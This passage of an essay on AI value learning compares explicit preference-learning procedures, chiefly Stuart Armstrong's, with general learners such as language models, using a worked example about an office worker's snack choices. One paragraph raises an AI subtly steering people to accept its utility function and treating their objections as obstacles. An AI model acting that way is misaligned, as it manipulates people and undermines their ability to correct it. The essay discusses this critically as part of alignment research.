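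Researchers also have to find these judgements in the brain, and Armstrong proposes doing this by testing what patterns of neural firing predict. If a pattern is supposed to mean "rabbit", researchers can check whether it predicts that a rabbit is nearby or that the person is about to talk about rabbits. If a pattern that supposedly means "hunger" only appears when people are having sex, that interpretation is wrong. But a contrived enough combination of neurons will match almost anything by accident, so researchers need a standard for which combinations to consider. They also have to decide whether unconscious judgements count. Someone who is afraid of flying and wishes she weren't has one judgement against planes and another against the fear. Armstrong accepts that calling any of these mental states "preferences" is a choice that the facts don't determine.

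Ruth has only a few of these judgements in mind at any moment. The procedure gets the rest from *one-step hypotheticals*, which are brief questions such as whether she would like soup if the machine sold it. Longer questions could create the preferences they are meant to reveal, but even a short one can set off a chain of reasoning. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives the example of asking whether ten firefighters should have gone into the burning Notre-Dame to save a relic, given a 10% chance that all of them would die. Few people have a ready answer, and any answer they work out will mix several partial preferences.

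*A theory of human values* discards judgements that people make outside "reasonable" situations, because drugs or brain surgery could make them endorse almost anything. This seems sensible, but it requires the designers to decide which situations are reasonable. If they exclude judgements a person makes when tired, for example, they have already decided which of that person's preferences count.

### Combining them

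The procedure distinguishes preferences about the world, such as wanting fewer people to go hungry, from *identity preferences*, such as wanting to be an honest person, and from *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences or about how to combine them. Armstrong designed it to handle conflicts such as the one between wanting a simple moral system and wanting nothing valuable lost.

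Suppose Ruth holds both of these meta-preferences and has to decide how her office should spend £1,000. It could buy mosquito nets or repair the old clock over the entrance, which the staff promised to do. Ruth cares about saving lives (weight 5), keeping promises (weight 4) and preserving beautiful old things (weight 2). With these weights, the nets score 5 and the clock scores 6.

Her wish for simplicity would keep the heaviest principle and reduce the other two weights to zero. Her wish to lose nothing would leave all three alone. One simple compromise is to multiply the two lighter weights by preservation's share of the total weight of the meta-preferences:

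| Weight of simplicity to preservation | Multiplier | Nets | Clock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 | Clock |
| 1 to 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 3 | Nets |
| 1 to 5 | 0.83 | 5 | 5 | Tie |
| 1 to 9 | 0.9 | 5 | 5.4 | Clock |

The procedure always gives an answer, which is one of Armstrong's main requirements, but the answer depends on weights that somebody has to measure. *Relative exchange rate between preferences* suggests copying how the person trades off her preferences, which means imagining her in situations far from her current one, where some of them are already satisfied. Measuring intensity would be easier, but it would favour Ruth's craving over her resolution if she feels the craving more strongly at six o'clock. Armstrong's default gives long-term preferences no special priority, though he expects many people's meta-preferences to do so.

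Meta-preferences can also act on themselves. "I want a simple moral system" is a simple preference, so a rule that rewarded simplicity everywhere would increase its weight repeatedly. "I want complexity in my values" is also simple, and could undermine itself. Armstrong avoids these loops by ranking the meta-preferences and allowing each to refer only to those below it. Ruth may ask for simple principles to get extra weight, but not for the final utility function to be simple. Armstrong says that self-referential preferences remain a problem.

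*Synthesising divergent preferences* works through a similar case from population ethics. The person has some sympathy for total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, and some for equality. She is also moved by a collection of examples and prefers simple models. The AI predicts how she would respond to arguments she hasn't heard. She would accept the logic of the "mere addition" argument, which starts from the premise that adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make things worse. But she would still recoil from its "repugnant conclusion", that a vast population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller, happy one. Her examples then conflict with her preference for simple models, and the result depends on how much weight each is given.

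Adding up scores is only one way to combine preferences. Suppose Ruth can divide the £1,000 and the two meta-preferences are equally strong. If the procedure adds up scores, it spends everything on nets and nothing on the clock, because by her standards each pound does more good when spent on nets. If it instead judges each split by whichever of her preferences does worst, it spends £500 on each (assuming that half a repair is worth something). Armstrong adds up preferences about the world but combines identity preferences with a smoothed version of the minimum, because they seem more fragile. If keeping promises is part of who Ruth is, classifying that preference as an identity preference could change where the money goes.

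Armstrong describes choices like this as "deliberate and somewhat arbitrary". He wants an adequate result and doesn't think there is an ideal one. He also says that if a small change to the procedure led to disaster, the whole approach would be flawed. That is a useful test, but it requires a working procedure, which nobody has built yet.

Commenters on *A theory of human values* raised two worries about its reliance on what each person happens to think. One was that if there is a single true morality, the procedure might devote only a small part of the world's resources to it. Armstrong replied that he found this unlikely but would include such a morality if there were strong evidence for it. The other was that many people have terrible meta-preferences. Armstrong said he would give more weight to these people's ordinary preferences. This may well produce better results, but the designers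 would then be deciding whose meta-preferences are terrible.

### Situations she has never considered

A utility function has to score every possible situation, and Ruth's judgements cover very few. Armstrong calls human values contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and thinks only the last is really difficult. One of his examples is an elected leader who starts to govern in authoritarian ways. People think they should resist tyranny and endure the ordinary disappointments of democracy. If the government has features of both, they may have no preference yet, and the one they form may depend on which facts they hear first.

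*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) gives an example of this problem from American law. Landowners traditionally controlled everything above their land, with no upper limit. After aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court agreed, partly because otherwise every transcontinental flight would expose its operator to countless lawsuits. A system could not have reached this conclusion from the old preference alone, without information about why people wanted to control the air above their land.

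Armstrong would extend a preference through the ideas that people associate with it. For example, someone who wants "natural" food may be thinking of food that is healthy, traditional and unpolluted, and those ideas are easier to apply in an unfamiliar world. But fruit grown in a tank might be healthy and unpolluted without being traditional, and a rule for deciding whether it counts as natural is another normative assumption. One commenter on the agenda gave a harder case. He values positive conscious experiences but has no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one, and he doubted that standard machine learning could help. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet do this.

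His practical advice is to avoid futures in which our moral categories break down, since he thinks large losses are more likely there than large gains. A future like *Star Trek* would be fine, because its writers built its dilemmas from concepts their audience already had. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he argues that a system becomes more capable partly by changing its model of the world, and that things will go "hideously wrong" if its goals stay as they were in the old model. If the snack machine starts to model food in terms of sugar, fibre and vitamins, it has to decide whether a fibre tablet is what Ruth meant by fruit.

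### What a complete map of the brain would leave open

Armstrong (2020) argues in *Learning human preferences* that preferences would be hard to learn even if brains were easy to read, because people's preferences, beliefs and biases may not be cleanly separate. In the discussion that followed, Steven Byrnes guessed that even a perfect model of the brain would not help without a function that takes a snapshot of it and returns the person's preferences. Armstrong thinks such a function is necessary.

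If random strings replaced all the variable names in a robot's code, an engineer could still run the code step by step and predict everything the robot does, but would have to decide which variable, if any, to call "preference". Similarly, a scan of Ruth's brain might show one circuit adding 6 to the score for crisps and another adding 4 to the score for fruit, after which she takes whichever scores higher. The scan would be equally accurate under three different interpretations. If both circuits express preferences, she wants crisps by a margin of 2. If the first is a bias, she wants fruit by 4. If the second is only a worry she picked up from diet magazines, she wants crisps by 6.

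Simplicity doesn't choose the right labels here either. The shortest description may treat the whole brain as machinery for selecting actions and leave the part labelled "preferences" almost empty, which is the indifferent pair again. A commenter objected that dividing a program into sensible parts often makes it shorter. For example, when hockey teams change ends after the first period, a description that separates the players' goals from their skills needs only one update, while a description that mixes the two has to be rewritten. Armstrong replied that the division that shortens a description most is unlikely to be the one that best isolates preferences, although he agreed that this was worth testing. The objection seems strong for hockey, where the players' goal is obvious and set by the rules, but it is weaker for Ruth, because no rules specify what she wants from her evenings.

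Armstrong thinks a richer idea of what a preference is would help. It could include the assumptions that preferences change more slowly than beliefs and that a red face and shouting indicate anger. In the optimistic scenario of *Learning human preferences*, a few such assumptions and labelled examples are enough for an algorithm to classify the rest of the brain correctly. In the pessimistic scenario, the brain uses the same machinery for different purposes. For example, moral feelings about purity draw on disgust, and Armstrong has argued that anchoring is formally very close to a taste. An algorithm could then classify every labelled example correctly and still make large errors elsewhere. A cleverer algorithm would do no better, because the categories are not well separated.

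An algorithm could perhaps copy the part of the brain that people use to interpret one another, but that part may be just as entangled with the rest, and identifying it would again require examples. A brain scan would still be useful, because it could show whether Ruth ever made a resolution or whether she believes the fruit is stale, and so rule out many explanations that fit her purchases.

### Other definitions

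In reinforcement learning, a *value function* estimates how much reward an agent can expect from a given state. Sotala suggests that human values are concepts that summarise the kinds of situation in which a person has received rewards, and that the good or bad feeling attached to each concept records its value. A machine would first learn what the person finds rewarding, then map her concepts and the feelings attached to them, and rank outcomes using that map.

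He cites an experiment on young children as a reason to examine a person's thoughts. The child points at one of two trays of treats and gets the treats from the other. Three-year-olds often point at the fuller tray, even though they understand the rule. A definition based on choice implies that these children prefer fewer treats.

Feelings are ambiguous too, because *wanting* something and *liking* it involve distinct brain processes, and an intervention can suppress one without the other. Sotala favours liking because he thinks wanting without liking may be closer to a compulsion, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture. On his account, Ruth's craving for crisps would count for little if she hardly enjoys eating them. He concedes that his framework doesn't yet fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires, which is the case that matters most for Ruth.

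In a comment on *Learning human preferences*, Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. Suppose Ruth takes crisps but approves when a machine gives her fruit. Her preferences are presumably the same in both cases, so the difference must come from a bias. This method might let a designer make fewer assumptions, but Martin expected that people would still have to label some biases. Approval can also be unreliable, for example when Ruth approves of fruit because her doctor is listening.

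Armstrong also considers *reflective equilibrium*, the state a person reaches when she has revised her preferences until they agree with her meta-preferences. He objects that this is too easy to achieve, since Ruth could do it by ceasing to care about anything. Someone who keeps revising her values until she reaches equilibrium may also end up with values very different from those she started with.

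| Definition | What Ruth wants at six o'clock | Main normative assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's synthesis | Fruit, if her meta-preferences give her resolution enough weight | Judgements in mental models are the raw material |
| Sotala's account | Crisps, if she enjoys them and doesn't merely crave them | Liking matters more than wanting |
| Approval compared with action | Fruit, if that is what she approves of | Approval is less biased than action |
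| Reflective equilibrium | Whatever she would still want after making her preferences consistent | Reflection improves preferences |

### Preferences as interpretations

Perhaps there is no single thing in Ruth's head that all these definitions describe. Several philosophers have held that a person's beliefs and desires are the ones a good interpreter would attribute to that person. Daniel Dennett calls one way of attributing them the *intentional stance*. You treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to want and what it ought to believe given its place in the world, and predict that it will act accordingly. This works well for a chess or Go program, even if nothing inside the program looks like a desire.

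Donald Davidson and David Lewis each published a paper called "Radical Interpretation", in 1973 and 1974. Davidson imagined an interpreter who knows neither what a stranger's words mean nor what she believes. The interpreter could adjust either one to fit the other, much like a planner and a reward function. Davidson's solution was *charity*, the assumption that most of her beliefs are true by the interpreter's own standards. Lewis started with all the physical facts about a man called Karl and asked what determines his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words, which is close to Byrnes's question about the brain. His answer was a set of principles, including that Karl's beliefs and desires should make sense of what he does and that they should be reasonable for someone with his history. Lewis regarded these principles as part of our concept of a person. He said that if they allowed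 two very different but perfect interpretations of Karl, that would show we had not yet found all the principles.

Armstrong agrees with Dennett that preferences are interpretations, but he uses them for a different purpose. Dennett's interpreter wants to predict behaviour, and can drop an interpretation that predicts badly. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, the interpreter wants to know which preferences to satisfy, and successful predictions don't settle that. Human empathy seems to serve both purposes. Armstrong thinks this is because our goals, our picture of our goals and our expectations of other people evolved together. A machine without that history could predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, and he says it would not be wrong.

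The commenter Veedrac thought this went much too far. He said that he prefers a happy life to one of pure agony, and that anyone who denies this is factually mistaken. He compared preferences to temperature. We can choose whether hotter things get higher or lower numbers, but some things are hotter than others on any scale. Armstrong replied that an arbitrary outside observer would not see us as having any specific preferences, and that it is enough for us to have them from our own point of view.

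Veedrac seems right about agony, and his analogy suggests a partial remedy. A thermometer needs fixed points, such as the temperatures of melting ice and boiling water. Similarly, an interpreter could start by assuming that agony is bad and joy is good. That would be a normative assumption, but hardly anyone would dispute it, and it would rule out accounts on which people spend their lives pursuing misery. It wouldn't settle whether Ruth wants crisps or fruit, because neither option is close to agony.

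Charlie Steiner, commenting on Armstrong's agenda, argued that the interpretive view leaves no "actual preferences" for the AI to check its answer against once someone has specified a model of people and a procedure for inferring preferences from it. The aim is then to model people as they want to be modelled. Steiner found this liberating but awkward to explain. Armstrong suggested saying that people have no *consistent* preferences, and that the AI looks for a good approximation to their inconsistent ones.

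People could still object to the result. Armstrong thinks some concerns don't fit into his procedure, such as the fear of a world that seems wonderful but is secretly horrible. He would let people use these concerns to judge the finished utility function. But he also expects almost everyone to say "no!" when a machine tells them what they really prefer, and he raised the possibility that an AI with a safe enough utility function might subtly steer people towards accepting it. A commenter pointed out that people would trust the AI less if they found out. A worse problem is that very little could expose a mistake if no fact can show that the procedure is wrong and the machine may treat objections as something to overcome.

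### Whether preference is the right target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* questions the project of finding out what people prefer and then maximising it. It argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, often at the moment of choosing. Some of those values may be *incommensurable*, meaning that no common scale measures them. Ruth may have no common scale for a promise and a clock, in which case the weights in the table above don't describe her. A utility function also doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable, and it is unclear what it means to satisfy someone whose preferences change or depend on context.

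The paper proposes that an AI should follow standards suited to its role, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. A general assistant, for example, would aim to be a good assistant. On this view, the snack machine doesn't need to work out what Ruth ultimately wants. It could remind her of her resolution if she has asked it to, give her the crisps if she insists, and refrain from selling her data to an insurance company.

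Armstrong defends utility functions on the grounds that people without one tend to lose value or drift. Someone who would trade chocolate mousse for cherry pie, cherry pie for maple pie, and maple pie for mousse will end up with a dessert that depends on the order of the offers. He adds that a complicated enough utility function can represent almost any preferences, even ones that depend on that order. *Beyond Preferences* replies that rational agents need not have a utility function, and that designers can build tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent only locally. Armstrong's point about representation doesn't help much here, since the greedy pair represents Ruth's behaviour just as completely.

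His better reply is that any working approach will have to solve most of these problems, at least indirectly. A standard of good assistance has to specify when to follow Ruth's resolution and when to follow her current request, and applying it requires some idea of what she cares about. The paper accepts part of this, since it recommends learning how people use evaluative concepts and allows reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on a common scale. But its proposal would move the normative assumptions from a formula about Ruth's mind into rules that she and her colleagues could read and argue about.

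## Why a generally capable learner may have the easier task

Ruth's colleagues have never seen a formal definition of preference, but most of them could tell you that she is trying to cut down on salt and regrets eating the crisps. A machine that learned about people as thoroughly as they have might be able to do the same. In a 2019 discussion of Armstrong's research agenda, a commenter said that the Occam's razor argument made it difficult to create an explicit preference learner, but not to have a generally capable system learn preferences. A superintelligent AI would probably know what people wanted it to do even if its builder had given no thought to how to define human preferences, though it might have no inclination to do it.

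Armstrong answered that it would not, because "what humans want" has no definite meaning until somebody adds assumptions that observation can't supply. But what humans say they want is a fact about the world, and so is what they would agree they want after reflection. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because if an AI can learn both of these facts, a designer may be able to build something useful by referring to one of them.

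### From predicting text to knowing about wants

A generally capable learner may learn about human preferences as part of learning to predict text. For each word, a language model in training incurs a penalty of −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave to that word. Take the sentence "Ruth had promised her doctor, but it was six o'clock and she was exhausted, so she bought the crisps." A model that has learned only which snacks are on sale might give "crisps" a probability of 50%, for a penalty of 1 bit. A model with some grasp of promises and temptation might give it 95%, for a penalty of 0.07 bits. Training adjusts the model to lower this penalty, so it rewards learning what people want and how they fail to get it.

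One commenter on value learning argued that we think of people as having goals because this lets us make good rough predictions from a simple model and very little information. For example, anyone who knows that Ruth wants to lower her blood pressure can guess that she reads food labels and asks for soup without salt, and doesn't have to learn each habit separately. But a system can predict behaviour well without this kind of understanding. A commenter on Armstrong's *Preferences and biases, the information argument* noted that simple statistical systems sometimes reveal more about people than those people know about themselves, while a typical psychologist might not claim to predict behaviour at all.

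Ruth's forty purchases come without comment, but human writing such as diaries, advice columns, apologies and novels is full of remarks that somebody wanted one thing and did another. One account of Ruth's evenings is that she likes crisps late in the day, and another is that she gives in when tired. Both predict the same purchases, but people who believe them write different things next. Someone who believes the first might write that she enjoyed every mouthful, while someone who believes the second might write that she felt awful by seven.

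A learner can predict such remarks without deciding which account is true. It only has to learn which account people would give, which is an ordinary fact about them. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, said in a podcast discussion with Shah that such a system would be amazingly good at answering "is" questions about what humans would say about "ought" questions. Evidence about what people would say accumulates, whereas ten more purchases would not have helped the observer choose between the accounts. Suppose people describe evenings like Ruth's as lapses either nine times out of ten or one time out of ten, and the two possibilities start out equally likely. If eight of the first ten descriptions call them lapses, the odds in favour of nine out of ten are about 530,000 to 1.

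The designers can then refer to the concept without defining it. They might tell the snack machine to get Ruth what she would be glad of tomorrow, and rely on it to understand "glad" as her colleagues would. Whether the machine would act on the instruction is a separate problem.

### Moravec's paradox and the cat pictures

Programs played good draughts decades before robots could cross a cluttered room. This is an example of Moravec's paradox, which is usually explained by evolution. Perception and movement are very old abilities that work unconsciously, so people can't report the rules they follow, whereas draughts is recent and anyone can write down its rules. Judging what other people want, or what someone means by a sigh, seems more like crossing a room than playing draughts.

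In a summary of his agenda, Armstrong concludes from this that designers will have to deliberately give an AI a human *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs and wants to others. He argues that an AI needs this ability to infer what people want from what they do, but that it will be very hard to build in because people have it by instinct and can't easily spell it out.

A commenter called this the weakest part of the summary and applied the same reasoning to recognising cats. People do that by instinct too, yet nobody had to build the ability into a machine deliberately, because the techniques that work best for cats also work well for many other things. Armstrong said he was willing to believe that the same methods might work for theory of mind if someone trained them on the right data, but added that this would not solve the problem that human values are underdefined.

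This is a large concession, because the paradox only concerns rules that people have to write. Once a system can learn from examples, the difficulty is finding the right ones. Armstrong has also said in a talk that nobody can deduce human theory of mind just by observing humans, since that would solve the preference problem. He added that a system needs at least some examples labelled by people. Human writing may already contain these labels, because people who write "I shouldn't have" are labelling their own actions as mistakes.

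Labels reflect the values of whoever supplies them. Armstrong's example is a programmer who builds a clickbait filter and sees it remove an article that is "obviously" fine. The programmer patches the filter as if fixing a bug, but the removal conflicts only with the programmer's own values and isn't an objective error. Such patches work tolerably well because people's values are similar. The developers of a general learner do the same when they adjust it until its answers look right to them.

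The development of machine learning also gives the general route some support. In another discussion of the agenda, a commenter cited Ian Goodfellow's remark that the field has been working on alignment for decades, since object recognition amounts to learning human preferences about how to categorise images. The commenter had never seen researchers need special methods for cases that involve human values. The other participant replied that such methods do exist, including IRL and other imitation learning that models the person giving the demonstration. That is correct, but on its own it doesn't show that a general learner needs these methods.

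### An algorithm that the AI's intelligence can't improve

One argument in Armstrong's agenda seems to support relying on general capability rather than explicit definitions. He imagines an AI that ends all meaningful human contact because contact is sometimes painful and people prefer to avoid pain. Most people plainly don't endorse total loneliness. Armstrong argued that if this is clear to us, it will be even clearer to a very intelligent AI, which will therefore avoid the mistake.

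A commenter objected that the agenda seemed to call for a purpose-built algorithm that infers and combines a person's preferences, then passes the resulting utility function to the AI. If the algorithm is separate from the AI, the AI's intelligence is no reason to expect the algorithm to work well.

Suppose the office's inference code uses noisy rationality with β = 1 and concludes that Ruth loves crisps. If her employer replaces the system that acts on this conclusion with a much more capable one, the code will still conclude that she loves crisps, and the new system will just be better at keeping them in stock. In a general learner, the part that learns about people improves along with everything else, so a more capable system should also have a better idea of what Ruth wants. Another commenter had a related worry about the agenda, because a utility function fixed at the start has to refer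 to a model of the world that the designers have already chosen. Other designs can let the AI learn the best model by interacting with the world.

Armstrong replied to the first commenter that the passage was about approximating an ideal. His full procedure involves millions of hypothetical judgements, and nobody could run it exactly. But if the procedure is a good definition of a person's preferences, a capable AI could estimate its output, much as people approximate a Bayesian calculation that is too complex to carry out.

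Armstrong expects such an estimate to be far from the ideal in many formal senses but still to avoid terrible outcomes. For example, suppose the ideal utility function gives 10 to a future of fruit with colleagues, 9 to crisps with colleagues, and −100 to fruit alone forever. The AI estimates these values as 8, 9 and −60. It will choose crisps with colleagues, which is 1 point worse for Ruth than the best option by the ideal standard. The AI's largest error, 40 points, does no harm because fruit alone still ranks last. Armstrong warns that arguments of this type need care.

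The commenter also asked how to tell an AI to optimise for what the ideal procedure would produce, and how anyone could be confident that the procedure captures what people care about. Armstrong pointed to the parts of the agenda that deal with these questions and agreed that both need more research.

His reply meets the original objection, but it makes the explicit route depend on a general learner for its hardest step, because the AI now uses its general knowledge of people to estimate what the procedure would output. The formal definition only gives the AI a target, in place of an ordinary phrase such as "what Ruth wants". Another commenter asked why even that was necessary. If designers can work out how both human and machine concepts connect to the world, perhaps they could point the AI to its own concept of human values and forget about specific partial preferences.

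### Whether this escapes the theorems

What people write is part of their policy, just as Ruth's answers are part of hers, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it too. Somebody could build a greedy pair for all of humanity, according to which everyone who ever wrote "I shouldn't have eaten that" just wanted to write those words. This pair would perfectly fit everything people have written, so adding more text to the data doesn't get around the theorem.

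The theorem applies to people too, yet they infer what others want all the time. Jern, Lucas and Kemp, in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, propose that an observer works backwards from someone's choices using a model of how people decide. If this is right, Ruth's colleague does roughly what an IRL program does, and already has such a model, or planner. The colleague can't have learned that planner purely from watching people choose, so some of it must come from human nature and upbringing.

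A general learner can pick up this shared planner by learning how people interpret one another. It can predict how people would divide Ruth's behaviour into wants and mistakes, and its predictions will improve with more data, but the data won't show whether that division is correct, which is the question the theorem is about. To infer Ruth's wants from these predictions, the designer has to assume, roughly, that what people would say about someone's wants is a good guide to what that person wants.

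Shah is comfortable with an assumption of this kind. He points out that nobody can deduce that the sun will rise tomorrow without assuming something, for instance that the future will be like the past, and that people happily build this assumption into their machines. In a reply to another researcher, he sketched what a similar assumption about values might look like. Let f(r) be how good a reasoner r is at moral reasoning by human standards, and choose the reasoner with the highest score:

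r* = argmax f(r).

The assumption is that whatever r* concludes ought to happen really ought to happen. The score itself is an ordinary fact about people and the reasoner. In this version, the reasoner best at impressing people might score highest, so the choice of standards matters a great deal.

The general route therefore needs a normative assumption too, but its designers may have much less to write down. An explicit learner needs 300 bits to classify Ruth's 300 doubtful habits. The designers of a general system could instead write a sixty-character instruction, or 480 bits, to classify habits as thoughtful people would. That is longer than the list for Ruth, but the same instruction works for everybody, whereas separate lists for an office of fifty people would take 15,000 bits. The instruction can be this short only because the system already understands it.

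### Taking psychology research as roughly true

Armstrong makes a similar suggestion in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*. He restates his view that behaviour contains too little information to reveal both preferences and biases, and says designers should fill the gap with as few assumptions as possible. If the AI is *well-grounded*, meaning it understands what human concepts refer to, it might be enough to point it to a body of psychology research and tell it to treat the findings as roughly true.

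The AI may have already read all of that research, but the instruction tells the AI to believe it. Without that instruction, the AI could treat a paper on anchoring as just more human behaviour, and the view that people are fully rational and always do what they want can explain any behaviour. An AI that takes the paper as roughly true has to give up that view, because the paper describes people making mistakes. It also learns something about those mistakes, for example that an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay.

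This suggests a limit to the information argument. One person's policy may not contain enough information to separate her preferences from her biases, but the behaviour of all humanity includes writing psychology journals, which describe such biases. The learner may need little more than an indication of which writings to trust.

A reader asked Armstrong whether he, as an intelligence who understands human concepts, could extract the right assumptions from a collection of psychology research. Armstrong said no, but he expected the result to be much closer to right than what other approaches would produce, and he thought people might be able to refine it. This seems fair. The machine could learn from the research that tired people often give in to temptation, but not whether Ruth was giving in last Tuesday. And when psychologists call a choice irrational, they are applying a standard of rationality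 that they can't justify by experiment.

The machine could instead rely on what Ruth says, but "I wish I'd had the fruit" may be sincere or may be a kindness to a colleague on a diet. A general learner can often tell the difference, because people also write a great deal about politeness and insincerity. But people have reasons for writing those things too, and the learner has to interpret those reasons. It could go on checking one statement against another indefinitely, but at some point it has to trust something, as people do, usually without noticing.

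Most of the 94 value alignment papers examined in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* refer to human values without defining them, and rely heavily on "preferences" as a stand-in. A research brief from the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich, IEAI (2026), finds that most widely deployed systems depend on the assumption that behaving in line with human preferences means behaving in line with human values. In practice, the "preference" may be no more than a record of which of two answers a stranger clicked on, and much of what people know about each other's wants never reaches the system. *Toward a Theory of Value* also warns that developers are replacing human annotators with synthetic data and with language models that act as judges, which could leave people with fewer ways to contest the values in a model. That would be a problem for the general route, because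 the case for it depends entirely on learning from human judgements.

### Labels in place of a definition

Steven Byrnes reads the Occam's razor paper as proving that there is no objectively best way to describe a person as an agent pursuing a utility function. He finds this unsurprising, because he doesn't think people are such agents. Shah shares this doubt, and put the chance that treating people as maximisers would turn out okay at about 10%.

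Byrnes would rather teach a machine the concept of wanting the way people learn concepts on the job. He imagines a new employee who follows Alice around a factory. Several times a day, Alice says that the Big Machine is "flooping" and whacks it. The employee gradually works out that flooping usually involves a certain noise, a loose belt and a gear out of place, though in some cases even Alice couldn't say whether the machine is flooping. In the same way, people could show many examples labelled "wants to take a walk" or "wants to be accepted" to a predictive model of humans. The model would form a concept of each and eventually a more general concept of wanting, with unclear boundaries.

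The theorem doesn't rule this out, as Byrnes says, because the labels supply the information that behaviour lacks. They are normative assumptions that people give one example at a time. The planner-reward form is only one way to state the problem, and people would still have to label Ruth's evenings even if her brain contains neither a planner nor a reward function.

Byrnes adds that the more labelled examples there are, the less it matters how the system generalises. With astronomically many, it could look up the answer, but nobody will have that many. Suppose whether someone wants a snack depends on twenty yes-or-no facts, such as whether she is tired, alone or on a diet. These can combine in just over a million ways, so a thousand labelled examples cover at most one combination in a thousand. For the rest, the system has to generalise from similar cases, and its measure of similarity may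 differ from ours.

### Would a machine have our concepts?

Some optimists expect machines to share our sense of resemblance because of the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which the AI researcher John Wentworth has developed. It holds that very different minds will arrive at many of the same concepts if they study the same world, because the world allows only certain economical summaries. A room full of air contains an enormous number of molecules, but anyone who wants to predict its effect on things elsewhere needs little more than its temperature and pressure. In simplified form, a summary f(X) of some system X is a good abstraction if it preserves everything X can tell you about things far away, Y:

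P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)).

The state of Ruth's brain this morning contains information about what she will buy, say and do next month. A short description of her beliefs and wants might preserve much of that information, though certainly not all of it. If so, a machine with no human upbringing might develop a concept like wanting by itself. It is more doubtful that it would also have the concept of a lapse, because "takes crisps when tired" predicts next month's purchases just as well as a description that calls taking them a mistake.

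A system that learns from human writing can rely on a weaker assumption, which is that a concept helps predict what people write. Such a system has to learn football's offside rule to predict match reports, even though the rule is not a natural feature of the universe. Similarly, a language model has to learn how people use "gave in", however arbitrary the concept may be.

But the system might use the human concept only to predict what people write, and do its own planning in other terms, perhaps with detailed simulations of the physical world. Designers would then have to translate between its concepts and ours. Shah, summarising an essay on this problem in his newsletter, noted that its proposals reduced the amount of translation needed, but that none explained how to do the first translation. Charlie Steiner, in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, wasn't sure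 what it would mean to match human representations if the AI is more intelligent than we are.

### Human judgement as the standard

People's judgements about wants and mistakes vary with their culture and with the order of the questions. A general learner can learn this variation as a fact about people. It can learn that Ruth asks for fruit when questioned at nine and crisps when questioned at six, and that her colleagues in another country would explain what she does in the evenings differently. But predicting all these answers better won't show which of them the machine should act on.

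The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* notes that preferences change over time and with context, which is a problem for developers who collect a label once and train on it repeatedly. People also value the same outcome differently depending on what they compare it with. Ruth might enjoy a free apple if she expected nothing, but be disappointed if she expected cake. The lecture recommends *social choice theory*, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, for thinking about labellers who disagree. It offers ways to compare voting rules, but someone still has to choose one and decide who gets a vote.

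Harder problems arise in situations that nobody has judged yet. In the discussion that cited Goodfellow, one participant distinguished three possible meanings of "generalising well". The easiest task is to answer new questions of the same kind as the training questions. A harder one is to go beyond them, such as writing 33 in binary after learning to write the numbers from 0 to 20. The hardest is to give better answers than the people who supplied the training data, as when a system learns an Atari game from human players and then beats them. Success at the first task doesn't ensure success at the others, and a machine that helps Ruth do better than her habits has to manage the third.

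Utilitarians, religious believers and people who think morality consists of rules mostly agree that one should give to charity and not steal from the poor, but their theories, taken to extremes, recommend completely different worlds. A system trained on everyday judgements could learn any of these theories and give the same answers in testing. Asking people about the cases where the theories disagree may not help. One participant warned that people might answer these questions worst, and that the AI might treat a confident but careless answer as strong evidence.

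Armstrong shares the concern about new situations. On AXRP in 2022, he mentioned Nate Soares's idea that capabilities will at some point become much easier to generalise than values. If that happens, a system could keep improving at science while its understanding of what people want falls behind. It might still predict what people would say about an unfamiliar case, but their answers may be hasty or contradictory.

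*New year, new research agenda post* accepts that training a large language model to learn preferences could work, but argues that we don't want an AI that only conforms to our average judgements today. A model trained on everything printed in 1700 might have understood what people wanted very well and treated slavery as normal.

An advocate of the general route can reply that human writing also contains standards for improving judgements, which a system could learn along with everything else. In the exchange with Shah, the other researcher suggested judging a superhuman moral reasoner by the signs people would look for, such as careful deliberation and results that ordinary people regard as good. But the same researcher said that how to get from human to superhuman moral reasoning was a completely unsolved problem.

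### What each side has to assume

Some people think a theory of preferences is necessary even if the AI does most of the learning. One commenter on Armstrong's agenda objected that the general route only shifts the problem to the AI. In the commenter's view, people would still have to keep a very capable AI trustworthy until it had worked out what they want, and would need a good enough theory to tell whether it had succeeded. The commenter compared our understanding of values to the foundations of mathematics about 120 years ago, which worked until someone applied them to extreme cases. Another commenter added that without a grounded definition, nobody can say how accurately a proxy measures what it stands for.

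The commenter who defended the general route agreed that a theory would help with evaluation but doubted that it was essential. The commenter could imagine trusting an AI because of a good theory of how to direct it towards helping people. A formal definition doesn't remove the need for human judgement either. If Armstrong's procedure gave the result that Ruth's deepest wish was to miss her train, people would reject the procedure because they already know something about Ruth.

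| | Explicit preference learner | General learner |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Choices or thoughts, in a form the procedure can use, reveal enough about the person | Human writing contains enough honest and sensible judgements about wants and mistakes |
| Concepts | A formal definition can capture what people mean by a preference | The system's concept of wanting is close enough to ours, including in unfamiliar situations |
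| Designers' knowledge | They can say in advance how people go wrong, or which of their thoughts count | They know which human judgements to refer to, and can make the system use them |
| Checking | Someone can tell whether the written assumptions are true of the person | People can recognise bad answers, and good answers in cases they understand are a guide to the rest |

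## How well language models infer what people want

If the general route is sound, language models should be good at predicting people and working out what they want, and should improve at both as they become more capable. Researchers have tested how well models predict choices and how well they infer goals from actions and requests. They have done much less work on how well models tell mistakes from preferences, a distinction that behaviour cannot settle according to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

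### Predicting what people will choose

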